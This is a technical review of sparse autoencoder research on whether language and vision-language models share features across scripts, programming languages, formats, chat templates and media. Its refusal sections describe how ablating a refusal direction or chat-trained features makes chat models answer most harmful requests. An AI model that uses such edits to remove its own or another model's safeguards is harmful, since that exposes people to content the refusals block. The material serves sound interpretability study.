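### Why the overlaps are so different

Karne's 0.73 is the overlap across all active features, while Verma and colleagues' 0.11 is the overlap across only the features that mark a language. A feature for elephants could count towards the first figure but not the second, because almost no language has elephants in 98 per cent of its texts. In Karne's result, three or four features out of 22 differ between the Serbian scripts. If those are the features that mark Cyrillic or Latin Serbian, the same dictionary could have an overlap of 0.73 on the first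 measure and near zero on the second.

This is the most likely reason for most of the gap, but neither study tested it. Karne did not apply Verma and colleagues' selection method to Serbian, and Verma and colleagues did not compare all the features active on a sentence and its romanized version. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration research, provides some indirect evidence. It reports that language models encode concepts identically in native and romanized text, and describes work from *RomanLens* (2025) in which models represented words in Latin spelling before writing them in another script. "Identically" is probably too strong, because even the two Serbian scripts activate somewhat different features.

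The selection method could exaggerate the difference. A feature that is active on 11 per cent of native tokens and 9 per cent of romanized ones would qualify for only the first list, although its activity hardly changed. But the shuffled sentences went through the same selection and kept an overlap of about 0.60, so cut-offs alone cannot explain an overlap of 0.11.

#### Everyday scripts and artificial ones

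Karne argues that romanized text is largely synthetic and rare in training data, so romanization changes how natural a text is as well as its script. Serbian is different because both its scripts are in everyday use, although Latin is more common online, at an estimated 70 per cent to Cyrillic's 30. Models may therefore have had enough training text in each script to connect the two. The low translation scores for several romanized languages support this explanation, but no experiment isolates it. People also write Hindi in Latin letters, yet Gurgurov and colleagues could still separate its scripts in late layers, though they did not measure how many features the scripts share. A direct test would use one dictionary to compare feature overlap for everyday and machine-made romanizations of the same sentences.

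#### Model size

Both groups found more overlap in larger models, but size explains only part of the gap between their results. Karne's earlier study found an overlap of 0.54 in a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, compared with about 0.11 in a Llama model of similar size. The two groups' most similar models are Llama 3.1 8B, with an overlap of 0.48 for Serbian, and Llama 3 8B, with about 0.25 for romanized text. The gap between these two is much smaller, which suggests that the model family or its dictionaries matter too.

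Larger models still have trouble with script. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports 13 per cent lower accuracy on questions about local knowledge when the question's language and the knowledge's source language use different scripts. That study compared different languages, so the Serbian test is still better evidence about the effect of script alone.

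#### Which tokens and which part of the layer

Karne read features at the last token, which is usually a full stop and therefore the same in both scripts. By then the model has processed the whole sentence, and features for individual letters may no longer be active. Verma and colleagues counted activity over all tokens, which gives such features far more influence. When Karne also tried averaging over tokens, script still had the smallest effect, but the results varied erratically between layers. So the choice of token doesn't seem to cause the ordering of the effects, although it could affect the size of the overlap.

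The SAEs also differ in what they reconstruct. Karne's reconstruct a layer's full activation, while those of Verma and colleagues reconstruct the activity of one component, the feed-forward network. Neither study tested whether this difference affects the results.

#### Tokenization

The same Serbian sentence has about 15 per cent more tokens in Cyrillic than in Latin letters. Karne found that this difference explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in overlap between sentences, but that test covers only the number of tokens, and changing the script also changes which tokens appear. Verma and colleagues argue that tokenization cannot be the whole explanation for their result, because the overlap remained low in the middle layers. However, a model can carry information about its input tokens through many layers. Shuffling preserves most tokens, and it left most of the listed features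 in place, so many of them may respond to the tokens of a particular script.

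## Do code, document format and chat templates get their own features?

The same loop can be written in Python or Java, the same table in HTML or Markdown, and the same question can appear on a web page or in a chatbot conversation. Researchers have compared web text and chats in some detail, but there is little evidence on code and document formats, and most of it is indirect.

### Code

Early dictionaries already had features tied to one kind of text. Besides the base64 features, Bricken and colleagues' 2023 dictionary had features for common words within a single genre, such as "the" in mathematical prose. The best-known code feature, from Templeton and colleagues' work on Claude 3 Sonnet, was active on a misspelled variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typos in English prose. The feature's restriction to code isn't clearly a source split, because a bug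 that breaks a program and a typo that a reader can ignore are different concepts. A single feature also isn't enough to tell how many concepts programming languages share.

More systematic studies look at neurons instead of SAE features. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used LAPE, the neuron version of the entropy method that Andrylie and colleagues applied to human languages, and found neurons specific to most programming languages in Llama 3.1, but not to Java or C#, which the model represents much like other languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) scored neurons by how active they were and how strongly they affected the model's loss, then disabled the highest-scoring ones to check their role. Some neurons mattered for a single language and others for code in general, and the middle layers held concepts that did not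 depend on the language.

These results resemble those for human languages, but they don't show whether a model has one feature for loops or several. Both methods select neurons by programming language, not by concept, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Shan, Qian and colleagues (*SAGE*, 2026) used SAEs to find security vulnerabilities and reported gains across 13 programming languages, though they cautioned about languages where they had little data. But they trained each SAE together with a classifier that labels code as safe or vulnerable, so the training loss directly rewarded features for vulnerability, which an ordinary SAE's loss does not. A classifier can also be accurate in 13 languages without shared features, by combining a separate feature for each language.

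Their measurements suggest why an ordinary SAE might represent vulnerabilities poorly. They subtracted the average activation for safe code from the average for vulnerable code. In deep layers, the length of this difference was below 5 per cent of the length of the overall average activation, or less than 0.25 per cent when both lengths are squared. A feature for vulnerability would therefore reduce the reconstruction error very little. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, since an SAE's offset can supply the average activation and the features only have to explain the variation around it.

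A direct test would be to write the same function in several programming languages, with and without the same bug, and check whether the same feature turns on for the bug in every language. Adding a prose description of the bug would extend the test beyond code. Studies of a single language, such as *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025), can't show whether a feature responds to bugs in general or only to bugs in that language.

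### Document format

Format should be easier to study than language. Converting a page from HTML to Markdown leaves its words and most of their tokens unchanged, so researchers can compare the features active on the same word in both versions. A sentence and its translation rarely match this closely.

Most of the relevant evidence concerns the broader question of whether SAEs represent a text's form at the expense of its meaning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Token Scale* that SAEs do this when they reconstruct one token at a time, because wording and formatting then compete with content for the few features that can be active. Wang and colleagues instead trained SAEs on chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's average activation. Their Cross-Chunk SAE uses that average to predict the average of another chunk from the same document, with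 the language model processing the two chunks separately. A third version combines both tasks.

They compared these with two SAEs that reconstruct single tokens. One used BatchTopK, and the other, called Temporal, also encouraged neighbouring tokens to have similar active features. All five SAEs had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active per input, and were trained on Qwen3.5 9B's activations for the same billion tokens of text.

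Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random features from each dictionary and looked at ten strong examples of each feature. They checked whether at least six of the ten shared a meaning that no simple surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. This was true of 34.8 per cent of Mean-Chunk features and 17.2 per cent of BatchTopK features.

The difference was larger in a test of reasoning. For each dictionary, they selected a feature for backtracking (abandoning one plan and trying another). They then rewrote passages to remove cue words such as "wait" but keep the change of plan. The Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66 per cent of the passages, while each token-level feature detected less than 5 per cent. On the original passages, which covered five kinds of reasoning, the Temporal SAE did best overall. A token-level feature that detects reasoning well can evidently still miss it when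 the usual words are absent.

This shows that a dictionary can tie a concept to its usual wording, but doesn't show the same for format. Averaging may favour format over individual words. In a chunk of 256 tokens, a feature active on one token contributes only 1/256 of its strength to the average, while an HTML feature active on every token keeps its full strength. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that averaging still favours any formatting it doesn't remove.

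Predicting a neighbouring chunk doesn't remove this incentive, because the neighbour usually has the same format and topic. A feature for "elephants in HTML" would help predict both, with one active feature instead of separate ones for "elephants" and "HTML". Format could also have helped the Cross-Chunk SAE in a search task. Given one chunk, it ranked the other chunk from the same document among the top five candidates 77.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the Temporal SAE. Wang and colleagues chose pairs with few words in common and candidates of equal length, but an SAE could still recognize that two chunks are both in LaTeX, for example.

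*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested a single concept, whether a question can be answered, on several datasets. Features from sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 transferred inconsistently to datasets from other domains. These datasets differ in topic, style and format, so any of the three could explain the inconsistency.

Researchers could isolate the effect of format by putting the same passages in plain text, HTML, Markdown, JSON and LaTeX and comparing the features on the content words only. Markup tokens probably have their own features, so including them would lower the overlap even if the content words kept the same features. As with scripts, researchers would need to compare the result with the overlap between unrelated passages in different formats and between paraphrases in the same format. Markup also moves words to later positions and puts more text before them, which could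 itself change their features. Researchers could measure this effect by adding the same number of irrelevant tokens before the words in a plain-text version.

Low overlap would still not show which concepts had split. To find out, researchers would have to vary the content within each format and look for pairs of features that respond to the same change, such as one for elephants in JSON and another for elephants in plain text. They should also check that the model can answer questions about the passage equally well in every format. Otherwise they could mistake poor comprehension of LaTeX for a separate representation of its content. The comparison of native and romanized scripts had the same problem.

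### From base models to chat models

Chats are also a format, but a chat model usually processes them instead of a base model. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on conversations. A template separates the turns of each conversation, using special tokens to mark where a turn begins and ends and a role name to show whether the user or the model is writing. The last template tokens come between the user's request and the reply, so at these tokens the model has already processed the whole request and can prepare its answer.

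Most web text contains no such template. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs trained on a base model still work after chat training. They trained one SAE on Mistral 7B and another on its chat version, both using the Pile, a general text collection. The table shows how much of the variance in the chat model's activations each SAE explained.

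| Text given to the chat model | SAE from the base model | SAE from the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Users' prompts | 52.3% | 62.6% |
| The model's replies | 49.7% | 54.4% |

The base model's SAE did worse than the chat model's on every kind of text, but both did worse on conversations than on the Pile. Switching from the Pile to replies lowered their scores by 11 to 15 points, while the gap between the two SAEs was 5 to 8 points on those texts. Neither SAE reconstructed replies well. The chat model's prediction loss on its own replies rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with reconstructions from the chat model's SAE and to 0.49 with those from the base model's.

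The table excludes about 0.2 per cent of tokens, which had extremely large activations. Nearly all of these were newlines or the marker at the start of a text. When Kissane and colleagues included them, the base model's SAE explained 32.2 per cent of the variance on the Pile, down from 60.9 per cent. Training it on the chat model for another 5 million tokens raised this to 65.4 per cent, close to the 69.4 per cent of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. A few structural tokens can make an SAE seem to transfer much worse than it does.

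Transfer failed for an early Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, whose weights changed more than usual during chat training. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer* also concluded that whether transfer works depends on the model and the type of further training. It found signs that some features can still transfer even when the dictionary as a whole reconstructs the new model's activations poorly.

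*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) separated the effect of the text from that of the model in six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using SAEs trained on the base models with web text. Switching the text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5 points, and switching to the chat model's activations added another 2 to 3. The Qwen models showed hardly any increase, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the many conversations in the base models' training data. If they are right, chats are less of a separate source for a model trained on many of them.

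They argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active, instead of creating new ones. To test this, they gave each base model and its chat version the same web text and selected the tokens where the two models' activations differed most, about 13 to 17 per cent of the total. On these tokens, the overlap between the two models' active features was 0.1 to 0.5. Format can't explain this difference, because both models received the same text. But the tokens were chosen for their differences, so the figures don't describe the whole text.

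### Refusal in web text and in chats

A dictionary can reconstruct chats fairly well overall and still lack a detailed feature for something important in them. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) tests this with refusal. Earlier research found that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request. Researchers compute it by subtracting the average activation after harmless requests from the average after harmful ones. A good dictionary should be able to rebuild this direction from a few features.

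The team trained two SAEs on Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of training data. One used the Pile, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The team formatted the Pile passages as user instructions in the chat template, so both training sets contained the same template tokens. Each SAE explained about 81 per cent of the variance in the kind of text it was trained on and 74 to 75 per cent in the other.

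The difference was much larger for refusal. The Pile-trained dictionary needed more than 32 features to rebuild the refusal direction as accurately as the chat-trained dictionary did with one. The chat-trained dictionary's two most important features for refusal were active on template tokens after harmful requests. The Pile-trained dictionary's top features were harder to interpret. One was active on template tokens, often after a reply instead of a request, and another was active on newlines in texts about chemistry.

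The Pile-trained dictionary did have a feature for harm, which was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" wherever they appeared in the request. That feature is less specific than one for a harmful request that the model is about to refuse. Removing the chat-trained feature's direction from the model's activations on 100 harmful requests suppressed refusals more effectively than removing the Pile-trained feature's direction, and slightly more effectively than removing the refusal direction itself.

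They also trained SAEs on the base model, one with chats and one with the Pile. The base-model SAE trained on chats reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the training text mattered more than which model the activations came from. Even 100 million tokens of users' instructions, without replies, produced a better dictionary for this purpose than 400 million tokens from the Pile. These results come from one very small model, with one SAE per condition and an older SAE design that uses an L1 penalty.

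Galichin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B with a newer TopK SAE. They chose features from a web-trained dictionary that were more active on harmful than on harmless requests in the chat model. Combining eight of these features gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.30 to the refusal direction, and combining 64 gave 0.51. Removing the 64-feature direction from the chat model's activations still lowered the share of safe responses to harmful requests from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, the same as removing the refusal direction itself. The web-trained dictionary therefore contained the features needed to reproduce this effect, but an auditor would have had to find dozens of them.

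When Galichin and colleagues chose 64 features in the same way from the base model's activations, only five were also in the chat model's set. They interpret this as evidence that chat training changed the features' roles. But the format also differed, since they read the chat model's activations at the last template token and the base model's at a line break after the request. Some of the 59 differences may therefore come from the template instead of the training.

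### Features on template tokens

Researchers can study what chat training adds with a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that reconstructs the activations of the base and chat models together. For each token, it computes one set of feature strengths shared by both models, but each feature has a separate vector for each model. If a feature's base-model vector has a length near zero, the feature appears to exist only in the chat model.

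*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a feature can look specific to a chat model even though the base model also uses it. The paper trained crosscoders on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chats. The L1 penalty on an active feature is its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. A shared feature with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 therefore has a penalty of 2. Replacing it with a base-only feature and a chat-only feature gives a penalty of 1 for each, which is the same total, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. The penalty can also shrink a weak base direction to zero even though the base model uses it.

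In tests, most of the 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only in the L1 crosscoder were not specific to the chat model. The problem nearly disappeared with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features. This limit favors a shared feature, which takes up one place, over a pair of separate features, which takes up two.

BatchTopK discourages split features in crosscoders, but not source splits in ordinary SAEs. A crosscoder reconstructs both models' activations on the same token, so both halves of a split pair have to be active together. An SAE receives a photograph and its caption, or a web page and a chat, as separate inputs. Each input needs only its own half of the pair, so the split doesn't increase the number of active features.

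About 40 per cent of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder were active mainly on template tokens. To test how much these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues ran the chat model's later layers on its own activations for template tokens and the base model's activations for all other tokens. The resulting predictions were at least as close to the chat model's normal predictions as those produced by adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 highest-ranked features to the base model's activations. Template tokens therefore accounted for much, though not all, of the difference between the two models.

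A feature that is active only on template tokens can still represent content. The refusal features in the chat-trained Qwen dictionary were active on these tokens after harmful requests but not after harmless ones. The template was the same in both cases, so the features must represent something about the request. Testing whether they belong to a source split would require presenting the same harmful request without a template and looking for another feature with the same function.

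Some researchers leave out template tokens when they look for features. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared six methods for training models on human preferences. For each model family, they followed the feature with the highest average strength across many prompts. That rule would favour template features, because every prompt contains the template, so they excluded special tokens, early template positions and tokens that recur in many prompts. This makes sense when looking for features of the content words, but it would also hide refusal features like those in the Qwen dictionary.

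### Why the mix of training text matters

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* attributes the poor refusal features to the rarity of harmful instructions in the Pile. Text about harm is common there, but harmful instructions are so rare that a dictionary of about 32,000 features gains little by reserving one for them. Templeton and colleagues had found that a concept's frequency in the training data strongly affects whether a dictionary represents it, and that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* also cites later work by Bricken and colleagues in which extra training text about bioweapons produced more features on that subject.

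Frequency also affects whether a concept splits by source. Suppose "elephant" has one direction in web text and another in chats, with a cosine of 0.5 between them, and only one feature can be active per input. If half the mentions of elephants in the training text are in chats, a single merged feature leaves a squared error of 25 per 100 mentions, which a second feature would remove. If only one mention in 100 is in a chat, the merged feature points almost exactly along the web direction and leaves an error of about 0.75 per 100 mentions. A second feature would then reduce the error much less, so that feature will probably represent something else.

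In the second case, the dictionary looks shared because it has one elephant feature for both sources, but its reconstruction of an elephant in a chat misses about three quarters of the squared length. A shared feature is stronger evidence of a shared representation when the training text contained enough of both sources for two separate features to reduce the training loss.

Adding chats to the training text should therefore improve the reconstruction of chats, but it may also split concepts that previously had one feature. The calculation doesn't show how often this happens, because real SAEs can combine a shared feature with a source-specific one. Training only on chats doesn't train the dictionary to represent web text well, and features that would have covered other subjects can instead divide chats more finely.

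In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) first trained SAEs on the kind of text that Gemma 3 had learned from. For the chat versions of the models, they continued training these SAEs on conversations, using prompts from two public collections and Gemma's own replies. Starting from the existing SAEs saves computing power and makes the two sets directly comparable. It also means that the chat SAEs begin with features suited to general text, and may keep many of them.

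He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the chat versions of Qwen3 using only educational web pages, but still found a feature that made the models refuse more often. To find it, they took a single example, a request for help with hacking followed by a refusal, and chose the feature that worked best among those active on several tokens of the reply.

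In Qwen3 4B, strengthening this feature raised the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, from 68.5 to 95.0 per cent for unsafe prompts and from 3.2 to 51.6 per cent for safe ones. The test counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot" as refusals. The feature may therefore represent the wording of an apology or refusal, which is common on web pages, rather than the kind of request that leads a chat model to refuse.

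## Is the split in the model or made by the dictionary?

A dictionary may have two features for one concept because the model uses two directions for it. It may also have two because the loss and the sparsity rule favour two features even where one direction would be enough. Counts of shared and source-specific features look the same in both cases.

Three studies of joint embedding models for images and text reach different conclusions. Papadimitriou and colleagues conclude that most features belong to either images or text, but that pairs of features connect the two. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* that the models have shared features and that ordinary SAEs blur them. Lee, Kwon and colleagues argue that the models themselves represent the same concept differently in images and text.

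### Pairs of features that connect images and text

If nearly every feature is active for only one medium, it is puzzling that CLIP can match a photograph with its caption. But two vectors can be similar without sharing a feature, as long as their features point in similar directions. Papadimitriou and colleagues measure this with a bridge score for each pair of features i and j:

bridge score = average(zᵢ × z′ⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

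Here zᵢ is the strength of feature i on an image, z′ⱼ is the strength of feature j on the matching caption, and dᵢ and dⱼ are the two features' directions. The average is over all matching image-caption pairs. If an image feature for elephants has strength 2 on a photograph, a text feature for elephants has strength 1.5 on the caption, and the cosine between their directions is 0.5, then that photograph and caption contribute 2 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the average. A text feature at right angles to the image feature would contribute nothing, no matter how often the two were active together.

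If all directions have length 1, the bridge scores of all pairs add up to the average dot product between the reconstructed images and their captions, ignoring the SAE's offset. Each score is therefore one feature pair's contribution to the similarity between matching inputs, and a fully split dictionary can still account for all of that similarity. The connections are often not one to one. In Papadimitriou and colleagues' dictionaries, an image feature for surfboards was connected to a cluster of text features for related descriptions.

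Many features are active for only one medium even though their directions barely distinguish images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the sparsity rule. Together, these results suggest that a feature can be active for one medium and still point in a direction that has meaning for both. They don't establish that the two media use the same direction, because two elephant directions with a cosine of 0.5 can also have a high bridge score. Pairs that are active on nearly every image and caption also score highly, but they make all images resemble all captions and so don't help find the right match.

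### The Iso-Energy assumption

Many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same vectors about equally well, so reconstruction alone can't reveal which one matches the model's own concepts. Dhimoïla and colleagues choose among them with the Iso-Energy assumption, which holds that a feature for a shared concept has the same energy in both media. They define energy as the average squared strength:

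average(zₖ²) over images = average(zₖ²) over texts

Equal energy is an imperfect test of whether images and text share a feature. An elephant feature that has strength 2 on 1 per cent of images and 1 per cent of captions passes, with an energy of 0.04 in each. If captions mentioned only half of the elephants in the photographs, the text energy would be 0.02 and the feature would fail, even though it represented the same concept in both.

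The training method for an aligned SAE uses a stricter criterion. It starts with a Matching Pursuit SAE, which picks the feature that best fits a vector, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats the process on what remains. The method adds to the usual loss a small reward for similarity between the feature strengths of an image and those of its caption.

They tested it on artificial vectors whose true features they knew. Each vector combined one strong feature marking its medium, image or text, with 19 shared concepts. In one dataset, each concept had nearly the same direction in images and text, and in the other, the two directions clearly differed. To score a dictionary, they paired its features with the true ones and averaged the cosine similarity between each pair's activation patterns, where 1 is a perfect match.

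| Directions of a shared concept | Standard SAE | Aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|
| The same in images and text | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Different in images and text | 0.83 | 0.81 |

When the directions were the same, the standard SAE learned single-modality features that did not exist in the data, which is direct evidence that a dictionary can create a split by itself. The aligned SAE did better, but its score of 0.52 is far from full recovery. When the directions differed, both SAEs scored about 0.82, so the added reward did not cause the aligned SAE to learn shared features that did not exist.

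### Same model, different dictionaries

Dhimoïla and colleagues then trained SAEs on vectors from six real models. To find out which features connect images with text, they added up the bridge scores of all pairs that include at least one shared feature, and divided this by the total for pairs of single-modality features. A ratio above 1 means that shared features account for most of the similarity between images and their captions. The table shows the ratio for different SAEs trained on the same CLIP model:

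| Type of SAE | 4,096 features, about 20 active | 32,768 features, about 50 active |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.46 | 1.71 |
| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching Pursuit, aligned | 4.23 | 2.69 |

The model is the same throughout, so the differences must come from the dictionaries. In the small dictionaries, alignment raises the ratio thirteenfold, but that increase is measured from the type of SAE with the lowest ratio, and an ordinary TopK SAE already has a ratio of about 2. In the larger dictionaries, BatchTopK without alignment matches the aligned SAE. Width and sparsity both change between the columns, so the table can't separate their effects.

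These ratios depend on a lenient definition of sharing. Dhimoïla and colleagues count a feature as shared if between 5 and 95 per cent of its energy comes from images. They report that the cut-off matters little, because for most features this proportion is close to 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

They also found that the strongest single-modality features of their Matching Pursuit SAEs had nearly the same direction, with an average cosine above 0.9, and that no two were ever active together. These features seem to be slight variations on a single feature for "image" or "text" rather than halves of split concepts. If the same is true of other dictionaries, energy-weighted scores such as that of Papadimitriou and colleagues overstate how many concepts have split.

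### Removing the single-modality features

If shared features carry the meaning that images and text have in common, a model should still match photographs with captions after the other features are removed. Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this by rebuilding each vector using only the aligned SAE's shared features. They then measured how often the correct match ranked first among 256 candidates, using web images and captions from the LAION collection. The last two columns show the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the distributions of image and text vectors are.

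| Model | Right match, all features | Right match, shared features only | Distance, all features | Distance, shared features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, small | 88.2% | 76.0% | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| CLIP, large | 90.9% | 89.1% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| OpenCLIP, small | 95.2% | 93.3% | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| OpenCLIP, large | 96.4% | 96.4% | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| SigLIP | 90.7% | 90.1% | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| SigLIP2 | 30.7% | 31.3% | 0.90 | 0.65 |

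Removing single-modality features shrank the gap between the average image and text vectors by more than 90 per cent, but it shrank the distance between the distributions by only a third. The small CLIP model lost 12 points of accuracy, and the average loss across the six models was 5.2 points on COCO and 2.6 on LAION. The paper nevertheless concludes that removing these features nearly eliminates the modality gap without harming retrieval.

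Simply subtracting each medium's average vector raised accuracy on LAION by about a point but left the two distributions almost as far apart as before, so retrieval alone is weak evidence for the aligned dictionary. Ordinary SAEs can also pass the retrieval test. Removing the single-modality features from the smaller TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries lowered the small CLIP model's accuracy by about 5 points, less than the 12-point drop with the aligned SAE. This supports the claim that shared features carry most of the common meaning, but not that finding them requires alignment.

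The test also covers only what the SAE reconstructs. The small CLIP model found the right match on COCO 71 per cent of the time with its original vectors, but only 53 per cent with the aligned SAE's full reconstructions. Some of the lost information may concern concepts that are represented differently in images and text, and removing features from the reconstruction can't show whether it does.

Another difficulty is that the training rewards the result it is meant to reveal. The reward had almost no effect at weights below 0.0001, while weights above 0.001 produced useless features that were active on every input. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) used alignment training to connect DINOv2, an image model, with RoBERTa, a separate text model, well enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Successful alignment therefore does not by itself show that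 the original vectors had features in common. Dhimoïla and colleagues partly address this concern with tests on artificial data, in which their method did not produce false shared features.

### Different directions for one concept

Lee, Kwon and colleagues train one SAE on images and another on text, without aligning them during training, so neither has to fit both media. They then compare the directions of the features. They call a difference between the image and text directions of one concept cross-modal feature heterogeneity, and measure it by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine and is 0 for identical directions.

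To find features for the same concept, they used 65 object categories from COCO's human annotations. For each category, they chose the image feature that best separated photographs with the object from those without it, and the text feature that best separated captions mentioning the object from those that didn't. The average distance between the two directions was 0.511, or an angle of about 61 degrees. In an SAE trained on both media, the best image feature and the best text feature were the same for only 16 of the 65 categories.

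Two SAEs trained on the same medium also learn slightly different directions. To estimate this variation, Lee, Kwon and colleagues trained two SAEs per medium with different random seeds, and compared features whose strengths had a correlation of at least 0.6:

| Features compared | Average cosine distance |
|---|---|
| Image and image | 0.168 |
| Text and text | 0.170 |
| Image and text | 0.560 |
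| Image and text, both in the most stable 10% | 0.34 |
| Image and text, both in the most stable 5% | 0.27 |

Random variation between runs can't explain most of the difference. A distance of 0.17 within one medium means a cosine of 0.83. If the errors in different SAEs are independent, they also reduce the measured cosine between image and text directions to about 0.83 times its true value. The measured cosine of 0.44 would then correspond to a true cosine of 0.53, so the distance would be 0.47 instead of 0.56.

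This correction assumes that the image-text pairs are as stable as the pairs within one medium. They may not be, since the distance falls by half, from 0.56 to 0.27, for the most stable features. Those features make up only about 4 per cent of the pairs, but we know their directions best. A distance of 0.27 still suggests a real difference, though merging two directions that far apart would lose only about 14 per cent of each one's squared length, compared with 28 per cent at 0.56.

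Matching errors could also inflate the distance. A photograph of a baseball game shows grass, uniforms and a crowd, while its caption may mention only the game. The image feature that best identifies baseball may therefore partly represent the field. In one of Lee, Kwon and colleagues' examples, image and text features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42. We can't tell from these numbers whether the two features represent the same concept in different directions or somewhat different concepts.

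Lee, Kwon and colleagues also prove that any modality gap implies heterogeneity. But they assume that matching images and captions contain exactly the same concepts, with no separate component for the medium. If every image vector contained the same "image" component, there would be a gap even if "elephant" had the same direction in both media. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether the concepts themselves differ between media.

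Contrastive training rewards similarity between matching images and captions, and common or strong concepts contribute most to that similarity. Lee, Kwon and colleagues suggest that rare concepts may therefore remain less well aligned. This would fit the smaller distances among stable features, which tend to have high energy. *Cross the Gap* (2025) points out that CLIP's loss only compares images with texts, never two texts with each other. Two phrases for the same thing could then have different directions, so a concept might not have a single direction even within text.

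### Why the synthetic tests disagree

The two studies' artificial data seem to contradict each other. Dhimoïla and colleagues found that a standard SAE fails when image and text directions are the same. Lee, Kwon and colleagues found that a single SAE for both media does well in exactly this case, with lower errors than two separate ones. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Dhimoïla and colleagues | Lee, Kwon and colleagues |
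|---|---|---|
| Type of SAE | Matching Pursuit | TopK |
| Size of dictionary | Equal to the number of true features | Four times the number of true directions |
| Features for the medium | One strong feature in every vector | None |
| Measure of success | Features are active on the right inputs | The SAE reconstructs the true directions accurately |

The strong medium features are probably the most important difference. In Dhimoïla and colleagues' data, every image contains a large "image" component, so an SAE can combine it with concepts and learn features such as "elephant, in images". Lee, Kwon and colleagues' data contain concepts that occur only in images or only in text, but these are as rare as any other concept, so their SAE gains much less from separating the media. Real CLIP vectors are more like Dhimoïla and colleagues' data in this respect, because they have a modality gap.

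The type of SAE may also matter. Dhimoïla and colleagues note that Matching Pursuit may learn duplicates of strong features, and it had the lowest ratio in their comparison on CLIP. The measures of success also differ. An SAE can reconstruct a true direction accurately by combining several features, none of which represents the concept alone. Training both types of SAE on both datasets and applying both measures would show which of these differences matters.

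The studies could therefore both be right about their own data, and both effects could occur in CLIP. Its image and text directions for well-represented concepts may differ by less than 0.5, and the dictionary may turn this moderate difference into completely separate features. Results on real vectors also suggest this. In the six models, the aligned SAE explained at most 2.2 percentage points less variance than the standard one. If it had merged most concepts at a distance of 0.5, the loss should have been much larger, unless features for the medium supplied the missing part. But the loss may also have been small because the alignment merged few concepts. When Lee, Kwon and colleagues added the same kind of reward to a TopK SAE, it hardly changed reconstruction and did not improve retrieval.

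### What carries over to language models

Neither study's results apply directly to language models, where later layers use the output of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore change a direction and observe the effect on the model.

Changing Brinkmann and colleagues' grammar features or Nguyen and colleagues' translation feature had similar effects in several languages, although the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text. This suggests that the effects come largely from directions that the model itself uses in several languages. The results don't show that most concepts work this way, and Bogdanov and Huang found that swapping shared features between languages often changed the model's predictions.

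For images, the evidence points more towards the model than the dictionary. Text-derived vectors failed to steer LLaVA-NeXT's image tokens. Naghashyar and colleagues found that text features had to change direction considerably to fit image tokens in early layers, but much less in later ones. The dictionary still affects the split, however. Liao and colleagues changed only how their SAE treated image patches, by encouraging each feature to cover one coherent region of a picture. This raised the proportion of features with matching image and text themes by 4.3 per cent at layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL.

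### What would settle the question

A decisive test would estimate concept directions without an SAE. Researchers could edit photographs to add or remove an elephant, change only the corresponding noun in the captions, and average the resulting changes in the model's vectors for each medium, so that background details such as grass and crowds don't affect the result. They would then measure the cosine between the image and text directions, and compare it with the cosine between directions estimated from two halves of the data within one medium. If the cosine between media were as high as the cosine within one medium, the model would have a single direction for the concept, and any split would come from the dictionary.

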